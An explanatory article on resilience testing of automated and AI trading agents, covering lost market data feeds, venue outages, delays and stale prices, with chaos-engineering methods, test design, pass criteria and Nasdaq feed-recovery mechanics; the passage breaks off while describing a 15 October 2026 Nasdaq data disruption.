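# Resilience Testing of AI Trading Systems: Lost Data Feeds, Venue Outages, Delay and False Prices

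## Automated trading systems and the purpose of resilience testing

An automated trading system is software that reads market data, decides what to buy or sell, and sends the orders itself. Banks, funds and specialist trading firms have run such systems for decades. All of them depend on things their owners only partly control: network lines, price feeds, the exchange's computers and, more recently, an AI company's servers. Resilience testing means deliberately breaking those things in a controlled setting and recording what the system does next.

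The trading agent is the part of the system that makes trading decisions. It may be a few fixed rules, a trained model or a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The rest of the system brings data to the agent and sends out its orders, and a fault there can lose as much money as a bad decision.

### The path of an order

In a small example system, an agent trades one company's shares, worth about $100 each, at one venue (an exchange or other platform that matches buy orders with sell orders). Whenever it buys shares, it sells futures on them at a second venue. Futures are contracts to trade at an agreed price on a later date. Each contract here covers 100 shares, so selling ten roughly cancels the gains and losses on 1,000 shares. The agent receives two copies of one market data feed over separate network lines, so that one cut cable does not stop the data.

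Suppose the order book, the list of unexecuted buy and sell orders at the share venue, shows buyers at $99.99 and sellers at $100.01. One seller cancels an offer of 300 shares, and the venue publishes the change in a message with sequence number 5,002. The venue can already fail at this point by publishing late, publishing a wrong price, or no longer publishing at all.

A program called the feed handler then applies the message to its own copy of the order book. Many feeds send mostly changes and only occasionally the whole book, so a single lost message leaves the handler's copy wrong until something corrects it. Without message 5,002, the handler's book still shows 300 shares that nobody is offering. The handler can detect the loss when 5,003 arrives straight after 5,001, and it can look for the missing message on the second copy of the feed. The second copy doesn't help if the fault is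 at the source, because both feeds then carry the same wrong message or no message at all.

The agent reads the order book and decides to buy 1,000 shares at $100.01. At this step it may crash, take too long, or use a stale price, meaning an old one that the market may have moved away from. It may also have the wrong figure for its own holdings. If the agent runs on an outside company's model, that company's servers can go down while both venues are still working.

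Before the system sends the order, a separate set of checks compares it with hard limits, which are caps on orders, positions or losses that the agent cannot override. These checks also depend on their inputs. If the price check uses the same frozen order book as the agent, a purchase at $100.01 passes even though the share price has dropped to $95.

The gateway, the program that holds the connection to the venue, translates the order into the venue's format and sends it. The venue replies that it has accepted or rejected the order, and later that it has executed some or all of it. Getting no reply is much worse than a rejection because it leaves the agent with an unknown order, and the agent may or may not own 1,000 more shares. If it sends the order again, it may end up with 2,000. If it does nothing, it may hold 1,000 shares with no futures to hedge them, and lose $1,000 for every dollar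 the share price falls. The agent can resolve this through reconciliation, which means comparing its record with the venue's, but only if the venue is responding.

Once the purchase is confirmed, the agent sells ten futures at the second venue. This order goes through the same steps over a different connection, so the purchase can succeed and the sale still fail.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of agents built on language models into four components: market intelligence (gathering data and news), strategy formulation, portfolio and ledger handling, and trade execution. Some of these agents read their holdings from a stored file at the start of each session, so a false entry in that file keeps affecting decisions long after the original fault has gone. Headlines and social-media posts do not come in one numbered sequence, so a missing item cannot be detected by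 checking for gaps, as a lost order-book message can.

### What the agents read and how fast they decide

An agent with fixed rules reads a few numbers and compares them. A typical rule might be to buy the share when the futures trade more than five cents above it. The decision takes microseconds, or less than one microsecond on specialised hardware.

A trained price predictor is usually a neural network that has learned from past order books. It might read the ten best prices on each side of the book, with the number of shares at each, in 100 snapshots taken a tenth of a second apart, for a total of 4,000 numbers. From these it calculates how likely the price is to rise, stay the same or fall in the next few moments, and a simple rule turns the forecast into an order. This takes from microseconds to milliseconds, depending on the network's size and the hardware.

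Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, mostly in a simulated market, and strengthens whatever behaviour earned the most reward. The agent typically reads its own position and open orders along with the market data, and directly outputs an action (buy, sell, cancel or wait). It runs at about the same speed as the price predictor because it too is often a modest neural network.

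A language-model agent reads text as well as numbers and calls tools, which are outside programs that fetch a price, search the news or place an order. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, use an earlier survey's definition of such an agent as an autonomous system that applies a language model's reasoning to tasks such as market prediction and risk assessment. A decision commonly takes seconds but can take minutes if it involves many tool calls. Yan and colleagues distinguish adaptive agents, such as the open system AI-Trader, which choose their tools and steps as they go, from procedural agents, such as NoFX and ValueCell, which run a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order.

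Real systems mix these types. Wang and Saxena describe language-model agents that only search for predictive signals and pass them to another agent that trades. A slow agent that processes news can therefore influence the trades of a fast agent that receives no news.

An agent's speed determines which faults matter. An extra 50 milliseconds of delay can ruin an agent that keeps buy and sell offers in the market and must withdraw them before faster traders take them. The same delay makes no practical difference to an agent that takes 20 seconds to make a decision. But even on a normal day, the slower agent may base its order on a price that is already 20 seconds old.

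EU rules on algorithmic trading do not depend on which technique an agent uses. As the law firm Macfarlanes explains, the definition requires "limited or no human intervention", and the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, includes strategies driven by machine learning among its examples. A system can meet the definition even if people control the trading process, as long as the algorithm sets individual parameters of the order.

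### Backtests, market stress tests and resilience tests

A backtest replays past market data to estimate whether a strategy would have earned money. Yan and colleagues ran one as their baseline, giving each agent $5,000 and replaying data from 1 to 31 October for about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index. They did not include fees or slippage (the difference between the price an agent expects and the one it gets). Their adaptive agent gained 7.81% over the month. One month can prove little, and the agent achieved this gain under conditions where every price arrived and every tool worked.

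A market stress test estimates how much the strategy loses when prices move sharply. Suppose the example system holds 1,000 shares and has sold ten futures against them, and the tester simulates a fall in the share price from $100 to $80. The shares lose $20,000 and the futures gain about as much, so the system passes easily.

A resilience test breaks an input or a connection and, at least at first, leaves prices alone. Suppose the tester makes the futures venue unreachable just after the agent has bought its shares. The share price then falls by $2, an ordinary day's movement, and the system loses $2,000 because the hedge that made the $20 fall harmless was never in place. The stress test could not have found this problem because it treated the futures as already sold.

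Besides measuring the loss, the tester checks whether the agent stopped buying, whether and how often it tried to sell the futures again, and whether its record of its holdings still matched the venue's when the connection came back. To separate the effect of the fault from bad luck, testers compare a clean run with a fault run that starts from identical conditions. Yan and colleagues use this comparison and alter one component at a time. They call this stress-testing, as software engineers commonly do, but they vary the agent's inputs and instructions rather than the severity of a market fall.

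### Why learned agents need resilience tests

When a trading system follows fixed rules, an engineer can look in the code for the rule that applies when a data feed stops sending messages. The rule might, for example, cancel all orders after half a second without one. If there is no such rule, the engineer can see that and work out what the remaining rules will do.

A trained network has no such line to look for. It turns any 4,000 numbers into a forecast, including numbers unlike anything in its training data. If the feed freezes for ten seconds and the system goes on taking snapshots, all 100 snapshots become identical. For a busy share that may never have happened in the training data. The network still produces a score for each outcome, and the usual formula turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

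p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(rise)) + exp(z(stay)) + exp(z(fall))]

Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 93.6% for a rise, 4.7% for no change and 1.7% for a fall. The three always add up to 100%, so no probability is assigned to the input making no sense. A high probability shows only that one score is well above the others, and the input may still be unlike the data the network learned from. A rule that trades only on forecasts above 90% would accept this one either way.

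Reinforcement learning has a related gap. If the simulator responded to every order during training, the agent was never trained on orders that get no response, and its behavior when that happens may be little better than random.

Language-model agents are harder to predict. Their training text surely included accounts of outages and wrong prices, so an agent may well write that the data look old and hold off trading, but it may also trade. Two runs from the same starting point can differ because these models usually pick their words with some randomness. An instruction not to use prices older than a minute makes the agent more likely to hold off, but the model can overlook the instruction, and it cannot follow it if the price arrives without a timestamp.

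This is a difference of degree, since large rule-based systems also surprise their builders, and an engineer can wrap a learned model in ordinary code that blocks trading on old data. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, notes in its April 2026 factsheet *AI in Capital Markets* that a designer can make a model trade more cautiously in unusual market conditions. It also warns that firms may struggle to explain, even afterwards, why an opaque model traded at a particular moment. If a trade is hard to explain even with a record of it, the agent's behaviour during a fault is harder still to predict from its design alone. Simulating the fault in a test gives the owner some direct evidence of that behaviour.

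### Use with real money in 2025 and 2026

AI trading still appears rare among professional firms in Europe. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports a survey of about 730 firms in the third quarter of 2025. The firms described 836 uses of AI, of which ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. About half of the uses were in production, and the rest were mostly in development or trial. Agents with access to tools made up 17% of uses, mainly for internal work, and firms classed 5% of all uses as highly autonomous. Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* notes that the survey was voluntary and not necessarily representative of EU firms. The number of uses is also a poor guide to trading volume, since a single high-frequency system can send a great many orders.

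Dutch figures point to wider use of AI in general. AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) found that 53% of 323 firms used AI or planned to within 12 months. Among proprietary traders, which trade with their own money, the share was 72%. Both figures cover any use of AI, so a firm that uses AI only to summarise documents counts the same as one that lets a model trade.

Private investors have been quick to try AI agents. The US broker Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May, limiting each agent to the money in a dedicated account. The Information reported more than 70,000 such accounts by early July, but customers were mostly experimenting, and some were apparently using their agents for research rather than trading. According to Robinhood (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened an account for an agent by 29 September. That is about 0.5%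 of its roughly 29 million customers.

Robinhood also says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes the agents as "transacting" that often, but Robinhood's wording does not support reading the figure as a number of trades, since looking up a price also counts as using a tool. The company did not say how much money was involved.

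Roberts reports that customers of eToro, Public and Coinbase can also connect agents. Robinhood has also announced agents built into its app for people with no technical knowledge. Roberts wrote that all customers would have access starting that week, but Robinhood promised the product "soon" to eligible US customers. Customers approve each trade a built-in agent makes unless they switch that setting off. They may have reason to switch it off, because Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops that runs a strategy repeatedly, including overnight, when few people will be awake to approve trades.

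In its terms for agents that customers connect themselves, Robinhood warns that the agents may "act on incomplete or outdated information" and may be difficult to stop in real time. A resilience test would cause these same faults. Robinhood does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents, and it leaves the customer responsible for checking that they work as intended.

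## How a resilience test is built

Most of the method comes from chaos engineering, which engineers at Netflix and other large internet companies developed to find out how their services cope with failures. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in four steps. Engineers choose a measurement of normal behaviour, predict that a fault will not change it, cause the fault for one group of users but not for another, and look for a difference between the groups. A test of a trading agent follows roughly the same steps. The biggest change is the definition of good behaviour, because an agent that keeps trading through a fault can lose more money than one that stops.

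### Stating the expected behaviour

Netflix judges its service mainly by how many videos customers start per second. The number follows a regular daily pattern, and a sudden drop means customers are having trouble watching. Engineers also monitor details such as processor load, but a busy processor matters little if videos still start. The system has fallbacks that let customers keep watching despite many faults. For example, if the program that records where viewers stopped watching fails, Netflix can start the video from the beginning.

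A trading system has no harmless substitute for a missing price. If it fills the gap with the last price it received, it trades on a stale price. For many faults the expected behaviour is therefore to stop, and the tester has to define what stopping means. For the example system that buys shares and sells futures against them, it might mean that after one second without data from the share feed, the system sends no new buy orders, cancels its open orders within another half-second, and keeps the futures that hedge the shares it already owns. It resumes only when it has a complete order book again and its record of holdings matches the venue's. The tester should write this definition down before the first run, since almost any outcome can look reasonable afterwards.

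### Choosing a test environment

The cheapest test environment is a replay of recorded market data. The system receives the messages in their original order and at their original pace, except for those the tester deletes, delays or alters. A replay can show whether the system detects a gap, how long that takes and what order it sends next. Once the system starts trading, the replay becomes less realistic because the traders in the recording cannot react to its orders.

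Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) measured this difference in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*. In 100 runs, they replayed orders from one hour of real trading and had an agent buy twice the number of shares on offer at the best price. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. They also placed large orders in a simulated market with 100 simple trading programs that could respond. There the price settled at a new level, partly because the programs now held different numbers of shares and valued further shares differently. The simulated result fits existing models of how large orders move prices better, but the researchers don't claim it is closer to the truth, since nobody can rerun a real market without the order.

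This weakness matters more in a resilience test than in an ordinary backtest. If a faulty agent sends the same purchase order 50 times in a live market, its buying will probably push the price up. In a replay, the price keeps returning to its recorded path, so the mistake looks cheaper than it would be.

Some test benches combine a replay with small trading robots and a matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers at a venue. One kind of robot adds new offers whenever the agent buys, which pushes the order book back towards its recorded state. This can help estimate normal profits, but it removes the price movement that a runaway agent would cause. Other robots imitate panicked sellers or flood the venue with orders that they cancel immediately. The bench can also delay messages to and from the agent.

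An interactive market simulator makes a closed-loop test possible, in which the agent's own orders change the data it sees next. The best-known open example is ABIDES. As Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019), in *ABIDES*, explain, it can run tens of thousands of trading programs with one simulated exchange, and every message between them passes through a central program. That program calculates when each message arrives:

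arrival time = sender's current time + sender's thinking time + network delay + random variation

A tester can therefore give one agent a slow connection, or give a language-model agent 20 seconds of thinking time during which it cannot respond to anything else. The tester can also change the central program to discard messages.

*ABIDES-Gym* (2021) explains that an agent in ABIDES is active only when it receives a message, although it can send itself a wake-up message for later. MAXE, the simulator in *Fast Agent-Based Simulation Framework with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2020), works the same way. If the feed goes silent, an agent that responds only to price messages will do nothing, and its open orders will stay in the market. It needs its own timer to detect the silence. Many real trading programs also wait for messages, so this is worth testing outside a simulator too.

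A simulator's weak point is its simulated traders. Balch and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how realistic the resulting market is. A $40,000 loss in a simulator is therefore only a rough guide to the loss in a real market, but the simulator can still show that the agent bought the same shares twice.

A venue's own test system uses the same message formats, login procedure and rejection rules as its live system, and regulators require some firms to test there. Bulda (2025), who works for the testing company Exactpro, compares such systems with simulators in *Market Data Solutions Resilience for Increased Stability of the Financial Ecosystem*, which covers the systems that collect and distribute market data. Bulda considers a venue's test system the best place to check that programs work together, but warns that it may not withstand heavy traffic. Some faults appear only under such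 load, for example when two processes change the same record at once. The orders in a test system also come from scripts and other firms' tests, so testers can learn little from its prices about likely losses.

The last option is a controlled drill in production (the live system). Only the live system has the real cables, settings and traffic. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shuts down live servers at random, but only during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Netflix also rehearses the loss of an entire Amazon data-centre region about once a month. It cannot switch the region off, so it redirects customers as if the region had failed.

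*Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a widely used summary of the method, tells testers to limit the "blast radius", which is the harm an experiment can do. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* cites the Chernobyl disaster, which began with a test of backup power for the coolant pumps, as an extreme example of the danger. A trading firm can restrict a drill to one stock and a hard limit of 100 shares. However, it usually can't use Netflix's comparison between two groups of users, because two copies of an agent trading the same stock affect each other's prices, so a fault in one copy can also change the other's results.

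Financial firms do run such experiments, though the public accounts are short. Basiri and colleagues cite a 2015 conference talk by Kyle Parrish and David Halsey about breaking a live brokerage platform without causing a financial disaster. *Executing Chaos Engineering in Production at a Critical Financial Institution* (Siqueira and Marques, 2026) reports that experiments in the live system of the Brazilian bank Bradesco exposed ten hidden vulnerabilities and cut the average time to detect a problem by 73%, according to the bank's own figures.

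The London Stock Exchange Group held a three-day event for the teams that run its post-trade systems, which handle trades after buyer and seller have agreed. Sudgen and Murphy report in *London Stock Exchange Group uses chaos engineering on AWS to improve resilience* that the scenarios included server failures, database restarts, network delays and stalled disks. The teams left with a list of changes to shorten recovery and improve alerts. Sudgen and Murphy wrote the account with Amazon, which sells the testing tool, and give no recovery times. Neither Bradesco nor the exchange group describes a test of a trading agent's decisions.

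### Specifying the fault

For others to repeat a test, its specification needs to state where the fault occurs, when it starts, how long it lasts, how severe it is and which other components fail with it. "The data feed fails" is too vague. In the example system, the fault could occur between the share venue and the feed handler, start 200 milliseconds after the agent sends a buy order, last 30 seconds and block every message on both copies of the feed.

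Changing any of these details can change the result. If the fault starts while the agent holds nothing and has no open orders, the worst outcome may be a missed trade. If it starts between the purchase of the shares and the sale of the futures, the agent may be left with 1,000 unhedged shares. If that gap lasts only a few milliseconds, a randomly timed fault will rarely hit it, so the tester should use the purchase order to trigger the fault.

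Tests should also include mild faults. A feed that loses 5% of its messages looks almost normal but leaves the system's copy of the order book slightly wrong, while a total loss is fairly easy to recognise. Basiri and colleagues cite a study in which 92% of catastrophic system failures came from mishandling non-fatal errors.

A fault that hits a component and its backup together needs its own test because the system should respond differently. If one of two data feeds fails, the system should switch to the other and keep trading, but if both fail, it should stop trading. A tester who cuts feed A, restores it and then cuts feed B may see the system pass both times without running the code that stops trading.

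Shared causes also make the joint fault more likely than it would be if the feeds failed independently. Suppose each feed is down for 0.1% of trading hours, and one outage in ten comes from something the feeds share, such as the venue's publishing system or a bug in the feed handler. Both feeds are then down together for about ten minutes in a year of 1,625 trading hours. If the outages were independent, both would be down for one-millionth of the time, or about six seconds a year.

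The same reasoning applies to an agent and the checks on its orders. If a real fault would freeze the order book for both, a test that freezes only the agent's copy will make the price check look more useful than it is. Testing every combination of faults soon becomes impractical, since ten faults already make 45 pairs. Testers can sensibly start with components that share a cable, supplier, data centre or piece of software.

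### Pairing a clean run with a fault run

A clean run and a fault run should be identical until the fault begins. This is hard to achieve in a simulator with many traders that make random choices. If they all drew random numbers from one list, a single extra draw by the agent under test would give every later trader a different number. Prices would then change even if the fault itself had no effect on the market.

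ABIDES avoids this by using one starting number, called a seed, to create a separate seed for each trader. The agent under test can then use any number of random numbers without changing those used by the other traders. Any change in the other traders' behaviour comes from changes in the market, for instance because the agent has bought shares that they would have bought. Balch and colleagues used this design for 100 pairs of runs. Repeating the clean run is a useful check because it shows how much the results vary without a fault.

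Deterministic simulation testing applies the same idea to a firm's actual software. Programs running on several computers normally behave a little differently each time, because messages arrive in a different order and processors switch tasks at different moments. In this kind of test, the tester controls the clock, the network and the order of tasks. The same seed then produces the same run, so an engineer can replay a failure that happened only once in thousands of attempts.

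The trading firm Jane Street uses this method on Aria, an internal message system that other teams build on when their software must stay available. Jane Street's *getting from tested to battle tested* describes several older tests, including a simulated network that delays and drops messages, and a trial copy of the system whose programs restart at random. The firm then tried a product from the company Antithesis, which runs an entire system inside a controlled virtual computer and searches for sequences of events that break it. The first run found two previously unknown bugs.

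In one later test, the software shut down a server that supplies recent messages to other programs. The server restarted from a saved copy that began at byte 315,567 of the message stream. Another program then asked for data from byte 313,425, which the server no longer had. The server should have returned an error, but it sent a block of zeros, which crashed the other program. The bug appeared only if the request came after the restart and before the server had refilled its memory, so a test that shut the server down at a slightly different time would have missed it.

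Jane Street caught the bug before it caused problems in live use. The firm is not an independent reviewer of the product, because it led Antithesis's $105 million funding round (Antithesis, 2025). The published logs are still good evidence that the method can find a fault the firm's other tests missed.

A language-model agent often cannot be fully deterministic because its model runs on another company's servers. The tester can record the model's answers in the clean run and reuse them in the fault run until the fault begins. After that, the agent needs fresh answers, which may differ for reasons unrelated to the fault, so the tester has to compare many clean runs with many fault runs.

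### Measures and pass marks

In another test of the example system, the agent owns no shares at the start. The line that carries prices and confirmations from the share venue fails for 30 seconds, while orders still go out over a separate line. Two seconds into the fault, the agent orders 1,000 shares. It receives no confirmation and sends the order again two seconds later. One second after that, the system detects that no messages are arriving and stops trading.

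The venue has executed both orders, so the agent owns 2,000 shares that are missing from its record. When the line returns, the system takes 12 seconds to correct the record and sell 20 futures as a hedge.

| Measure | What the tester records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Time from the start of the fault until the system marks the data as invalid or stops trading | 5 seconds |
| Orders sent on invalid data | Number of orders based on missing, old or false data | 2 |
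| Peak unintended exposure | Highest value of positions the agent did not mean to hold, or meant to hedge | About $200,000 |
| Position gap | Largest difference between the agent's record and its actual holdings | 2,000 shares |
| Time to recovery | Time from the end of the fault until the record is correct and the hedge is in place | 12 seconds |
| False halts | Number of times the system stops when there is no fault | 3 in 200 clean runs |

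Profit would be a poor pass criterion for this test. If the share price rises by 20 cents before the system sells the futures, the agent gains $400 on its unhedged shares, and if the price falls by the same amount, it loses $400. The agent makes the same mistake both times, but a test based on profit would pass one run and fail the other. Averaging profit over many runs doesn't help much, because the gains and losses largely cancel out.

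For most of these measures, the pass mark should apply to the worst run. If 99 runs have no unintended exposure and one reaches $2 million, the average is only $20,000. An average can still be useful for comparing two versions of a system.

False halts belong on the list because a system that never trades would score perfectly on everything else. A shorter time limit for silence detects faults sooner but causes more unnecessary stops. The recorded hour that Balch and colleagues used contained 86,615 order events, or about 24 a second, so a second of silence in that share would be a fairly good sign of trouble. In a share with one event every five seconds, a one-second limit would stop the agent almost constantly.

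### How many runs are enough

Passing a test once is weak evidence if the agent's behaviour varies between runs. Suppose a language-model agent buys on a stale price in one run out of 20. A single run will miss the problem 95% of the time, and ten runs will miss it about 60% of the time. The tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

The same calculation gives a limit on how often an agent might fail after it has passed every test. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent passes in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

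(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 50 passes and no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/50, or 6% (the exact figure is 5.8%). An agent that fails about once in 17 attempts could therefore pass all 50 tests by chance. The tester needs about 300 passes in a row to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. A single failure in 50 runs raises the bound to about 9%.

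The rule holds only if the runs are independent. Fifty runs of a fully deterministic agent under identical conditions give the same result, so they count as one run. To learn more, the tester has to vary the seed, the market data, the agent's holdings or the exact moment of the fault. The bound also applies only to conditions like those tested, so 300 passes on quiet mornings are no evidence about the opening minutes of a volatile day.

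Because a language model's answers vary, testers have to repeat each test even when the data stay the same. Turning down the model's randomness makes its answers more consistent, but a slightly different headline or timestamp can still lead to a different decision. A run of 90 decisions at 20 seconds each takes half an hour, so 300 runs one after another take more than six days. Testers can shorten this by running several copies at once or by starting each run just before the fault.

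Results also go out of date as the system changes. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* recommends automatic experiments that run continuously, and Jane Street runs its Antithesis tests every night on the latest version of its code. A firm that uses an outside company's language model has an extra reason to test on a schedule, because the supplier may update the model even when the firm's own code stays the same. The 300 passes would then be results for an agent the firm no longer uses.

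## Loss of the market data feed

A trading system that loses its market data can usually still send orders, because orders travel over a separate connection. It therefore has to detect the loss before the agent trades on an outdated order book. The feed handler does this by counting messages and timing the gaps between them.

### How a feed handler detects missing messages

The US exchange operator Nasdaq distributes market data as a one-way broadcast. According to Nasdaq's *MoldUDP64 Protocol Specification*, the exchange sends each packet of data once, however many firms are listening. If the network drops a packet on its way to one firm, the exchange doesn't find out. Each packet therefore starts with the sequence number of its first message and the number of messages inside, from which the handler calculates where the next packet should begin:

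next expected number = number of the first message + count of messages in the packet

If a packet starts at sequence number 5,000 and holds two messages, the next packet should start at 5,002. If it starts at 5,003, the handler has missed one message.

If a firm receives both feed A and feed B, the handler uses whichever copy of a message arrives first and discards the duplicate. If message 5,002 is missing from both, the handler requests another copy from a separate server. Nasdaq limits each reply to what fits in one packet, so filling a long gap takes many requests.

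A snapshot is often quicker. Nasdaq offers a service that sends every order currently on display, followed by the sequence number from which the handler should resume the live feed. Suppose that number is 9,000, but the live feed has reached 9,400 by the time the snapshot is complete. The handler must save the live messages that arrive during the transfer, then apply those from 9,000 onwards in order. If it loads the snapshot and continues from message 9,401 instead, it creates a new gap of 401 messages. This mistake is easy to miss in a test with light traffic, because few messages arrive during the transfer.

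### Silence and heartbeats

A feed handler can detect a gap in sequence numbers only when another packet arrives. If ten seconds pass without another message after message 5,003, the handler can't tell from the data alone whether the line is dead or nobody has traded or changed an order.

Nasdaq typically sends a heartbeat every second, a packet that contains no messages but carries the next expected sequence number. If the last message the handler received was number 5,003, a heartbeat with the number 5,004 confirms that it is up to date, while 5,006 means that two messages are missing. If several seconds pass without any packet, the line or the transmitter has probably failed.

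Heartbeats also let a system use the same time limit for all shares, including those that trade only every few minutes. The network can drop heartbeats too, so the limit should be long enough to allow for at least one missing heartbeat.

Heartbeats don't catch every fault. They confirm that the transmitting program is running, but that program may have stopped receiving order changes from the rest of the exchange. The heartbeats then continue with the correct number while the order book stays frozen. To detect this, the system needs a second source of information. The example system hedges shares with futures, so there is good reason to stop trading if the futures price keeps moving while the share's order book doesn't change at all.

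### A missed cancellation

Nasdaq gives every displayed order a reference number for the day, and later messages use that number to reduce or remove the order. In the sequence below, the handler misses message 5,002 on both copies of the feed and fails to recover it.

| Number | Message | Shares on offer at $100.01 at the venue | Shares on offer in the handler's book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Add order 71: sell 300 at $100.01 | 300 | 300 |
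| 5,001 | Add order 72: sell 200 at $100.01 | 500 | 500 |
| 5,002 | Delete order 71 (missing) | 200 | 500 |
| 5,003 | Execute 200 shares of order 72 | 0 | 300 |

The 300 shares left in the handler's book are a phantom order, which can stay there all day because the venue has no reason to send another message about order 71. A missing "add" message is easier to detect, since a later message will refer to an order the handler has no record of. The phantom becomes obvious only if the share price rises. Once buyers bid $100.03, the handler's book shows a bid higher than an asking price, even though the venue would already have matched those orders.

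In the meantime, the phantom can change a forecast. Many price predictors use the order imbalance, which compares the number of shares that buyers want with the number that sellers offer:

imbalance = (shares bid − shares offered) / (shares bid + shares offered)

Suppose buyers want 400 shares at $99.99. Just after message 5,002, the true imbalance is (400 − 200)/600, or +0.33, a sign that the price may rise. The imbalance calculated from the handler's book is (400 − 500)/900, or −0.11, a sign that the price may fall.

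### What missing and repeated values do to an agent

Suppose an agent calculates a moving average of the last five prices, taken one second apart: $100.00, $100.10, $100.20, $100.30 and $100.40. The average is $100.20. The agent buys when the latest price is more than 50 cents above the average, so it does nothing here. If the fourth price is missing and the software stores a zero in its place, the average drops to $80.14. The latest price is now $20.26 above it, and the agent buys.

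Other software stores a special value that means "not a number". The average then also becomes "not a number", and any test of whether a price is above or below it comes out false. The agent won't buy by mistake, but it also won't follow a rule to sell when the price drops below the average. The problem can outlast the gap in programs that keep a running total by adding the newest price and subtracting the oldest, because that total remains "not a number" until somebody resets it.

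Repeated prices from a frozen feed make the market look calm. Many strategies hold more shares when prices move less. For example, an agent might divide a risk allowance of $500 by the typical price movement, so it holds 1,000 shares when that movement is 50 cents. If repeated prices bring the measured movement down to 5 cents, the agent buys until it holds 10,000. If the feed stays frozen, the measured movement reaches zero and the division fails.

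A trained predictor can make similar mistakes less visibly. Software usually rescales each price before passing it to the network, by subtracting a typical price and dividing by a typical variation. If the typical price is $100 and the typical variation is 50 cents, a missing price stored as zero becomes −200. A simple range check would catch that, since most normal inputs lie between −3 and 3. But if the software fills the gap with a zero after rescaling, that zero represents a price of exactly $100. A range check won't catch this, even if the share now trades at $95.

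Missing snapshots can also make price changes look faster than they were. Suppose a predictor is designed for snapshots a tenth of a second apart, and the feed is down for ten seconds while the price rises by 20 cents. If the software joins the snapshots from before and after the outage, the rise looks 100 times as fast as it was. Developers can give the predictor an extra input that marks which values are missing, and remove data at random during training so that it learns to use those marks. This helps most with gaps that resemble the ones in training.

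A language-model agent gets its data from tools, and a failed tool can return an error message, an empty list or no text. An error message at least shows that something went wrong. An empty news list is as ambiguous as a silent feed, because there may be no news or the search may have failed. If a price is missing, the model may try again or decline to trade, but it may also use an earlier price from its session or one from its training data, which may be years old. Testers should try error messages, empty lists and missing text separately. A safer tool always returns a status and the time of its last update, and a check outside the model rejects any order without a recent price.

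These effects follow from how the software works, but they don't show how often a particular agent will make a bad trade. Its owner can measure that with a replay. *MoldUDP64 TotalView-ITCH Replay Server*, by the developer jamisonrobey, describes a program that replays recorded Nasdaq data at its original pace and resends missed packets on request. A tester could place another program between this server and the feed handler, discard 0.1%, 1% and then 5% of the packets, and compare the agent's orders with those from a clean run. Incident reports from exchanges and data vendors are a poor substitute because they mostly describe feeds and servers, and seldom how a trading model responded to missing data.

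### Six test cases

| Fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| One copy of the feed fails | Continue on the other copy and alert a person |
| Both copies fail | Send no new buy orders, cancel open orders and keep existing hedges |
| One group of symbols fails | Stop trading those shares and anything the agent prices from them |
| The feed freezes at its last value | Treat it as a failed feed, even if heartbeats continue |
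| Recovery is slow | Stay stopped until the book is complete, and switch to a snapshot after a set time |
| A burst of old messages arrives when the feed returns | Use them to rebuild the book, but make no trading decisions until the data are current |

The loss of one copy can last a whole day. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Hit by Multicast Data Glitch* reports that the New York Stock Exchange notified clients of a data problem at 7 am and, at 11:50 am, told them to use the B feed for the rest of the day. A firm relying on feed B alone has no spare copy, so the test should leave feed A off for hours and then cause a gap in feed B.

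The loss of data for a group of symbols can go undetected because most of the data still arrive. On 4 September 2013 a fault stopped one of six channels that carried quotes for Nasdaq-listed shares. The exchange's parent company, NASDAQ OMX (2013), said the outage lasted six minutes and affected symbols from PC to SPZ. A handler with one timer for the whole feed can miss such a fault because messages on the five working channels keep resetting the timer. The handler needs a separate timer for each channel.

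Recovery is slow when the gap is large. At 50,000 messages a second, a two-second gap contains 100,000 messages. If 40 fit in a packet, the handler needs 2,500 requests. If it makes them one after another and each takes a millisecond, recovery takes 2.5 seconds, and another 125,000 live messages arrive in that time. The handler has to save the live messages and apply them after the missing ones.

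The server that resends messages may also be overloaded. The data vendor Databento had a gap in its Nasdaq data during a very short burst of traffic, and its attempts to recover the missing packets failed under the load. Databento's *Unrecovered gaps in Live data for Nasdaq TotalView* explains that its software marked the order book as possibly wrong, as a handler should. Databento would normally have moved customers to a second server, but a monitoring problem earlier that day prevented it from bringing that server online during trading hours.

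When a feed returns after a 30-second outage, it may deliver 30 seconds of messages in one second. An agent that treats each message as new will trade on prices up to 30 seconds old. Nasdaq timestamps its messages in nanoseconds since midnight, so the handler can calculate each message's age. The handler should let the agent resume only when that age is back to normal.

Testers should also vary the length of the outage. WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq Blames Network Issues for Friday Options Data Outages* describes four outages in one day, of 17 seconds, 40 seconds, 62 seconds and almost 12 minutes. A system that copes with the three shorter outages may fail during the longest, for instance because it runs out of memory for saved messages.

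### The Nasdaq disruption of 15 October 2026

At 11:27:50 am New York time on 15 October 2026, Nasdaq warned clients about gaps in the data from its site in Carteret, New Jersey. Biswas (2026) reported for Reuters that the intermittent gaps affected all of Nasdaq's US stock exchanges and both the A and B copies of their feeds. Nasdaq told clients to switch to the feeds from its Chicago site and to request any missing data.

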